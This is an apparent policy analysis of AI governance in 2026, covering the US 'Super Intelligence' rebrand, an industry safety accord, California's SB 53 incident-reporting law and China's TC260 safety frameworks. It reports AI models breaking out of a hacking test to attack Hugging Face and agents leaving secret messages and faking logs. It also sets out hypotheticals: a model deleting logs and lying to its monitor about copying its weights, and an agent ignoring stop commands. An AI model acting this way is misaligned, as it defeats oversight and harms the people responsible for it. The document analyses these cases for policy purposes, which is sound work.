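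Trump's stated reason was that the technology had outgrown its name. The order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), says that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that they amplify human ingenuity as well as imitating it. Trump had tried out the new name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a poll on his Truth Social account that drew more than 50,000 votes, 65 per cent favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order mentions no other consultation.

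The order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which includes spam filters. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless amended.

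Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition and consider whether it should replace the old one. No proposal was public by 6 December, when Giella was still giving the old definition. Kratsios had to send his draft to the president but did not have to publish it, so he may have met the deadline without anyone outside the government knowing.

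A new definition could have practical effects that the new name doesn't. Wiley Rein lists the laws that might need changing, including those that authorise NIST's work on standards and federal research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. If Congress limited the term to the most capable systems and wrote that definition into those laws, a hospital's sepsis program might fall outside NIST's mandate on AI. If the definition kept the present scope, little beyond the wording would change.

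### A future system loses its name

Since well before 2016, "superintelligence" had meant an AI that far exceeds human ability. Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'*, before the order came out, that Trump had taken over an existing term of art. The federal term differs from the older one only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same in speech, so the same sentence can mean two very different things.

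| Sentence | In the older sense | In the federal sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress should ban superintelligence. | Nobody may build a system far more capable than people. | Spam filters and route planners become illegal. |
| Agencies should adopt superintelligence quickly. | Ministries should hand work to a system nobody may be able to control. | Ministries should buy more software. |
| Nobody knows how to control superintelligence. | A statement of the control problem | False of most programs in use |

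The first sentence is close to what Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in December, when he called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI. An official following the order would have to explain that Sanders did not want to ban what the government calls Super Intelligence (SI). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Under the government's terminology, such a system is a type of SI with no official name of its own.

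Agencies could still write "artificial general intelligence", the term Congress used for the Pentagon's committee, since the order replaces only "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". But general AI need only match people, while the control problem is most serious for systems that exceed them. The borrowed definition is also odd because it describes systems that work towards objectives set by people, when much of the worry about superintelligence is that it would pursue other objectives.

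The change will probably make federal documents much harder to search and make it a little harder to write clearly in them about the control problem. According to Inside the Suits, the White House fact sheet already refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies", though Biden's order did not use the term. Any effect on what the government tests or funds is harder to see, because the order leaves existing legal duties unchanged and sets no budget. After two months, the visible results were changes to the wording of websites and tenders. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities.

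### Objections and mixed compliance

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. He was defending a slightly looser version of the older meaning.

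Other critics had more practical concerns. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warned of a terminology problem for organisations whose compliance programmes use the word "AI". Wiley Rein made a similar point about international standards and state laws. A company that sells the same product to a federal agency, the state of California and a German hospital may now have to use two sets of terms to describe it.

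Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December, though both terms still appeared on the websites of several leading agencies. The State Department described Pax Silica, its programme on AI supply chains, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but used "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an October cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records.

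The change went less smoothly at other agencies. One day after the order, the Pentagon announced an initiative using the old term, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote the new one as a single word, "superintelligence". The health department's recent press releases did not use the new term, though its National Institutes of Health put up banners telling visitors that they might see both. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), the source of these examples, also reports concern that the word had become a test of political loyalty. Trump gave some reason for that concern when he called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

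The order allowed much of this. Inside the Suits notes that it set no date for the switch and exempted documents already issued. On 2 October the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had a new title and no longer used "AI".

### An accord to police themselves

On the day he signed the order, Trump met technology executives at the White House and agreed a voluntary safety accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He then posted two pages with the signatures on Truth Social. The White House had not put the text on its website by the evening of 5 October, according to Inside the Suits, so the terms are known mainly from press reports.

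Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, apparently internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and board scrutiny. An engineering team limits what an agent can reach, internal auditors check that the limits are in place, an outside firm checks the auditors, and the directors read the results. Large companies check their accounts in much the same way.

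Financial audits work because accountants have agreed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether a model is under control. An auditor can verify that a company monitored all its agents, as it had promised. Validating the monitoring, by judging whether it would catch an agent that was hiding something, requires a standard. The testing centre would be an obvious body to write that standard, but press accounts of the accord don't mention it being given the job.

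The accord followed a summer in which models had broken out of tests and attacked real organisations. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, links the accord to alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will verify this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance argued against regulation on the day the accord was unveiled and said the administration preferred to work with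 AI companies.

The accord is weak and imposes no obligations, but it covers more than the June order, which dealt only with cyber risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of building public confidence that the technology works as intended. That phrase could apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The accord brought near-term safety and long-term control back together in federal policy.

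### A small office that reports to the White House

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, and other staff have left.

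The White House has taken a larger role in running the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage it jointly, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

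Critics fear that politically appointed officials could tone down findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in this area. Others argue that a small office will have more influence, and perhaps more money, if it is close to the president. Both could be right, since an office inside the White House might tell the president about a hacking risk sooner but never tell the public that a favoured company's model deceives its testers.

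In early October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The security frame now has much more senior backing than the Commerce Department's civilian testers do, because the NSA sets the cyber threshold and an intelligence chief leads the task force.

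Even so, the most damaging change to the centre's work happened under its second name, when it stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, a month before the order renaming AI. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal road-safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the centre has tested the latest models for anything beyond hacking and weapons, or whether any such tests found anything.

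## California's law on reporting AI incidents

Federal testing is voluntary, but since 1 January 2026 California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state. Incident reporting has long been a routine way to handle failures in fields such as aviation, and SB 53 extended it to loss of control over AI. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, state officials said the law did not require a report.

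### From a veto to a narrower law

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made companies assess whether their most powerful models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Eight California members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

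Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the bill he signed a year later. Industry opposition probably explains more of the difference between the two bills, since Wiener softened the second to overcome it.

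After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. They proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the experts' recommendations for his July amendments to SB 53. One version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, required annual outside audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits before Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, so the law relies more on companies' disclosures than on outside checks.

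### Whom the law covers, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Biden's revoked order used the same threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. No California agency has the European Commission's power to add a capable model that falls below the threshold. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators, starting by January 2027.

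Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
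- evade the control of its developer or user.

These cover misuse and loss of control but mostly leave out reliability. Suppose a model gives hospitals the wrong dose for a common drug and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough, but the model hasn't helped with a weapon, done anything resembling murder or evaded anyone's control. California therefore separates the two concerns more sharply than the EU, whose code at least lists unreliability as a possible source of systemic risk.

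Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they set capability thresholds and apply safeguards, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessors, recognised standards, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance, responses to incidents, how the company will update the document, and the risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries give California some information about what happens inside a laboratory before a model goes on sale, when the EU's powers are least certain.

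The law doesn't specify how strict a framework must be. This gives companies a poor incentive to promise little, since they comply by keeping whatever promises they make and face a penalty if they fall short.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million a year, and far less for the biggest developers. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers.

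| Kind of incident | Harm required | Evidence a developer would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Access records, and a link between the breach and the injury |
| A catastrophic risk that comes about | Harm on the scale of the definition | Casualty or damage figures, and the model's part in causing them |
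| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | A way to tell loss of control from an ordinary fault, and a link to the injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased | A record of what the model did that the model couldn't alter |

If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under the category in the first row until someone was hurt. By then the link between the theft and the injury might be impossible to trace. Signatories to the EU's code must report such a breach within days.

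Only the last kind of incident covers near misses, and it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. The exception makes sense because laboratories would otherwise have to report experiments that succeeded in provoking deception.

### Two hypothetical incidents

Suppose a developer uses its frontier model to maintain the software in its data centres. On 3 March an engineer compares the network's records with the model's log of its work and finds that, for a week, the model has been deleting log entries showing that it had given itself permission to copy its own weights. When the monitoring system queried the model, it reported that its permissions had not changed. The model hasn't copied anything, and nobody is hurt.

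Only the last kind of incident could apply. The model gave its developer's monitor a false account during ordinary work. The developer must still decide whether this was deception or a bug, since a badly written clean-up routine would leave the same gap in the log. The false reply is good evidence of deception. Any written reasoning about avoiding detection would be too, as would similar behaviour when engineers recreate the situation. The developer must then judge whether catastrophic risk rose materially. It probably did, because a model that could secretly copy itself out of the company might later act where nobody could stop it, and the report is due by 18 March.

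Suppose an airline builds a customer-service agent on the same model. One night it starts approving every refund request and ignores repeated commands to stop. Staff take six hours to cut off its access to the payment system, and the airline loses $40 million. Most people would say the airline lost control of the agent, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report the incident. Nobody gained access to the model's weights, the loss is well below the $1 billion threshold, nobody was injured, and the agent didn't try to deceive its developer. Even an indirect injury, such as a technician breaking a wrist while rushing to unplug a server, might have required the developer to report it.

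The airline has no duty to report in either case, because the duty falls on the model's developer. The developer's 15 days to report start only when it discovers an incident, so they don't start if it never hears about the refunds.

### What counts as loss of control

The law makes "loss of control" a ground for a compulsory report but doesn't define the term. Stix and colleagues, who name SB 53 among the laws that use the term, found no common definition that officials could act on. They found no suitable definition in other industries either. Loss of control can mean that a vehicle turns away from the driver's intended path in the car industry, that the remote pilot can no longer command the aircraft for drones, and that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data in computer security.

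Suppose a frontier model that sets insulin doses confuses two units, and three patients need emergency treatment before nurses switch it off. This is loss of control by analogy with the car, because the model departed from the path its users intended, but not by analogy with the drone, because the nurses could still command it. The International AI Safety Report would not count it either, since regaining control was easy. On the car reading, SB 53 requires reports of ordinary medical errors by frontier models and becomes partly a near-term safety law. The drone reading limits this ground for reporting to the control problem. A company's lawyers will presumably prefer the drone reading unless a court or the state rejects it.

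Settling what counts as a reportable AI incident could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Security staff have been classifying cyberattacks for decades, but the institute adds that there are no agreed methods yet for evaluating loss of control.

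Stix and colleagues recommend managing loss of control through a system's use, access and permissions, which suggests a more practical test for reporting. Legislators could require a report whenever an agent uses access that nobody gave it or keeps acting after an operator withdraws permission. This rule would cover the refund agent without anyone having to decide what control means. It would also cover an agent that opened the wrong folder, so it would need a minimum level of seriousness, but officials can set a figure for that more easily than they can agree on what control means.

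### The first year

An incident during a test of the hacking ability of OpenAI's models exposed the gap. The company had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test. The models found a flaw in the one service that connected the test network to outside software libraries, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

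For three of the four kinds of incident, Snow was almost certainly right, since nobody is known to have been hurt and no reported damage came near $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception, is harder to judge. KQED reported that the law excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the research group METR later in August found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring, but it is debatable whether it materially increased catastrophic risk, and under SB 53 the company makes the first judgement.

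There is little other evidence of how the law is working. Fortune (2026) covered a February complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which SB 53 makes binding, when it released a coding model that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised totals for legislators in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

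The attack seems to have changed some positions that two years of argument about hypothetical dangers had not. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to expand SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of making "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. He also wanted advice on outside evaluators and a kill switch, both of which had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

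### New York, and a federal order against state laws

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It covered events such as a model acting in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury, and the Hugging Face attack could well have qualified.

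Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it the following year, using much of the language of California's law (CalMatters, 2025). She announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A shorter deadline is useful, but less so if the law requires few reports.

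Eight days before Hochul signed, President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list those it found most burdensome, and he threatened some states' broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination rather than a law about catastrophic risk, in keeping with the administration's objections to work on bias.

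The executive order could not repeal state laws, and it did not stop states from passing more. SB 53 remained in force, and by October 2026 Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California had prepared for federal rules by letting its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. In September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements and would support state legislation until Congress acted.

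### What a report is for

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so the state collects facts in the meantime. For this purpose, a 15-day reporting deadline is reasonable, but leaving out most near misses is a serious flaw. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses because disasters are rare, and the same would presumably be true of AI.

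Reports can also help someone respond to an emergency, which requires speed. Gruetzemacher (2026) sets out the steps of a response in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Someone detects and verifies the incident, and responders then contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as computing power or network access. Before lifting those restrictions and starting recovery, they must remove the threat, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies elsewhere.

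The right way to contain an incident depends on its cause. If several trading agents drive one another into a spiral, an automatic circuit-breaker can halt them, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. This works because the agents aren't trying to defeat it. A system that works against its overseers may adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends measures that people authorise in stages. Responders might begin by isolating a few machines, then shut down networks or data centres, and in the most extreme case turn off electricity. The later stages could kill people, for example by cutting power to medical equipment, so responders need to be fairly sure that the threat is real.

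SB 53's reporting form would not help responders much. It asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Responders would also need to know where copies of the model might be, which passwords it had obtained, which systems it could still access and whether the developer had already stopped it. Some of this information would be out of date within minutes. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents may move faster than people can make decisions. In those cases, even a report filed within 24 hours would be useful only for finding out what happened.

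The developer would normally have to act first, since it can stop its own computers. If the model had escaped, cloud companies and network operators would have to help, and the state might need federal or foreign authorities to reach machines outside California. The Office of Emergency Services can forward a report to other agencies, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order a shutdown.

In November, state officials proposed wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing and verified plans for shutting models down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors. These changes would give the state authority to act on incident reports, but legislators have not yet adopted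 the proposals.

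## China's safety framework and its talks with the United States

California's emergency office could do little if an AI model copied itself onto servers in China. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though they had not settled which incidents it would cover. By then Chinese officials had been writing about human control of AI for five years, often in documents that also covered censorship, faulty software and chip supply.

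### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that it can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models or control over politically sensitive content. An official who wants better AI *anquan* might want a diagnostic program that misses fewer tumours, a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects or a model that can't escape its operators' control. Some translators keep both meanings by writing "safety/security", as the translation newsletter ChinAI did for a 2025 report by a state research institute.

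The word "controllable" is ambiguous too, since it can mean that China controls its own technology or that people can control an AI system. Party leaders have long wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant the first. A Chinese model that ran on Chinese chips would meet that aim even if it ignored every command to stop.

### The framework of 2024 and its revision

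TC260, a committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology and include invented facts and poor performance in changing conditions. Application risks come from its use and include cyberattacks, help with weapons and threats to "ideological security". TC260 also counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk, evidently with the United States in mind.

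The last of the 26 risks is that AI might become uncontrollable in the future. TC260 describes systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from people.

A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical measures. The only measure for loss of control is efficient emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. TC260 prescribes the same measure for AI's disruption of the social order. It makes sense for a power grid, but it may not cover a model that copies itself out of a laboratory, because that model may never have been used in a key sector.

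In its more practical general advice, TC260 tells organisations in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. It says service providers should report incidents promptly, and the authorities should prepare emergency plans and hold drills. These measures apply to failures of every kind. TC260 also uses "loss of control" for self-driving cars and medical systems that fail after an attack or improper use, so the framework describes ordinary breakdowns and a machine takeover in nearly the same words.

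Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260 added a third class of "derivative" risks, such as job losses and energy demand. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it spreads. A chatbot that gives bus times in one town would presumably get a low grade, and an agent that runs a national power grid a high one. The grades don't account for how a model tends to behave, so two equally capable grid agents could get the same grade even if one of them regularly worked around its operators.

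Loss of control became much more prominent. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in commentary quoted by China Daily, called the change a "major leap" and pointed to a new governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The subject also comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). In the appendix, TC260 calls for a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority", and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. One-click control, like the stop button in the EU's AI Act, works only if the system doesn't interfere with it.

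| | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative |
| Place of loss of control | Last of 26 risks | A listed risk, a governing principle and the first item in an appendix |
| Technical measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control |
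| Testing by developers | Regular safety tests in general | Regular tests for loss of control in particular |
| Emergency duties | Prompt reports, plans and drills for AI incidents generally | Monitoring and emergency response aimed at loss of control |
| Legal force | None | None |

The duty to test may be weaker than it appears in English. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, sets Chinese and English wording from version 2.0 side by side. In the English, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for loss of control. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and only describes developers testing regularly.

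The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, can also cover misuse and malfunction. TC260 applies it to misuse by terrorists who obtain knowledge of nuclear or chemical weapons from a model. Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the glossary's entry on the term, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. Under his definition, people have lost control if a system fails to operate according to their objectives, or if they can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition would cover a malfunction such as Tesla's failed glare detector. Chinese experts therefore have the same trouble separating malfunction from loss of control as the American and European officials who put the term into law.

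Neither version is binding. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview, describes the first as neither a law nor a national standard. Sheehan and Singer compare the second to NIST's voluntary risk framework, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that TC260 had issued a version 3.0 by 23 September 2026 and that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control that month.

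### What the binding rules test

China's binding AI rules mostly concern the content people see. The first two sets, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to complete "safety/security evaluations". Sheehan writes that these evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, extended this approach to chatbots and image generators. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that a company keeps in-house. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

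TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024) lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable for it to pass.

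The last group concerns reliability, so near-term safety has a small place in the binding rules. TC260 also advised providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for either behavior, so a model that concealed its actions from its developer could pass if it answered the questions well.

Still, China already requires testing before release. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, describes these requirements as stronger than any in the United States. If Chinese officials decided to test for deception or self-replication, they could add questions to an existing procedure, while Britain would first need a law. The exemption for in-house research would remain a weakness, as it is in the EU's AI Act.

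### Control in the leaders' texts

An expert committee of China's science ministry wrote in 2021 that people should "ensure that AI is always under human control". This norm was one of six in an ethics document with little legal weight. In October 2023 Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in almost the same words in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

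The next important text was for a domestic audience. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Party didn't define safety, but Sheehan noted that the phrase appears in a passage on public security, after food, drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity, while online content has a separate section. He concludes that the leaders meant large-scale dangers like industrial disasters and epidemics. Later commentary was less consistent. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

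At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. In its October recommendations for the 2026–2030 national plan, the Party leadership called for better AI governance and named AI among the new fields in which China needed stronger national-security capabilities. It gave much more attention to spreading AI through the economy.

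On a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi repeated that AI must develop under human control, while President Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Gold reported that week in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi's wording had barely changed since the 2021 norms, which suggests a settled view, but it is also easy to repeat because it commits China to nothing in particular.

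### Real concern or positioning

Evidence that China's concern is real comes first from its scientists, who have more influence on policy than its technology executives do. In 2021 Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that general AI able to improve itself would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, has signed several warnings about extreme risks. The scientists' views differ, and by 2024 Gao was describing general AI as a distant possibility.

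The framework's timing is further evidence that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, even though it published an English translation. Sheehan and Singer, who reach this conclusion, point out that the framework came out during China's own Cybersecurity Week, a few days before the UN General Assembly meetings. Those meetings would have been a good place to present it if the main aim had been to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer also suggest a motive unrelated to diplomacy, which is that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too.

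There is also good evidence that loss of control is a limited priority for China. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, which was enough reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration. They were also at least as worried about falling behind the United States, and Chinese policy advisers often repeat that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Officials have done little to follow up. AI Safety in China reported that a revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI without new legal requirements, and that new guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

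The think tank's ranking may be the best guide to what Chinese policymakers believe. They can take a risk seriously and still rank it well below others. Weak enforcement doesn't prove insincerity either. If it did, it would count equally against the United States, whose June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't mention loss of control. The matter would be settled if China made a real sacrifice for safety, such as regulators delaying a leading company's model because it had deceived its testers. None of the evidence for real concern includes a decision like that, and drafting standards requires much less sacrifice.

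### Nuclear weapons, and a cargo ship

In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their first agreement on human control of AI, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

The understanding was narrow, and neither side was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also left out the systems that inform the person who decides. A president with full control of the decision could still make a terrible one if early-warning software misidentified a flock of birds as missiles.

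Something similar seems to have happened at a lower level in the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a Chinese commentary that relies on a CNN report, American military analysts used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and got the operation cancelled. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

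If CNN's four sources are right, an ordinary reliability failure, an invented fact, nearly caused an armed confrontation between nuclear powers. People were in charge throughout, and one of them prevented the boarding by checking the evidence. A rule requiring human approval would not have guaranteed that check.

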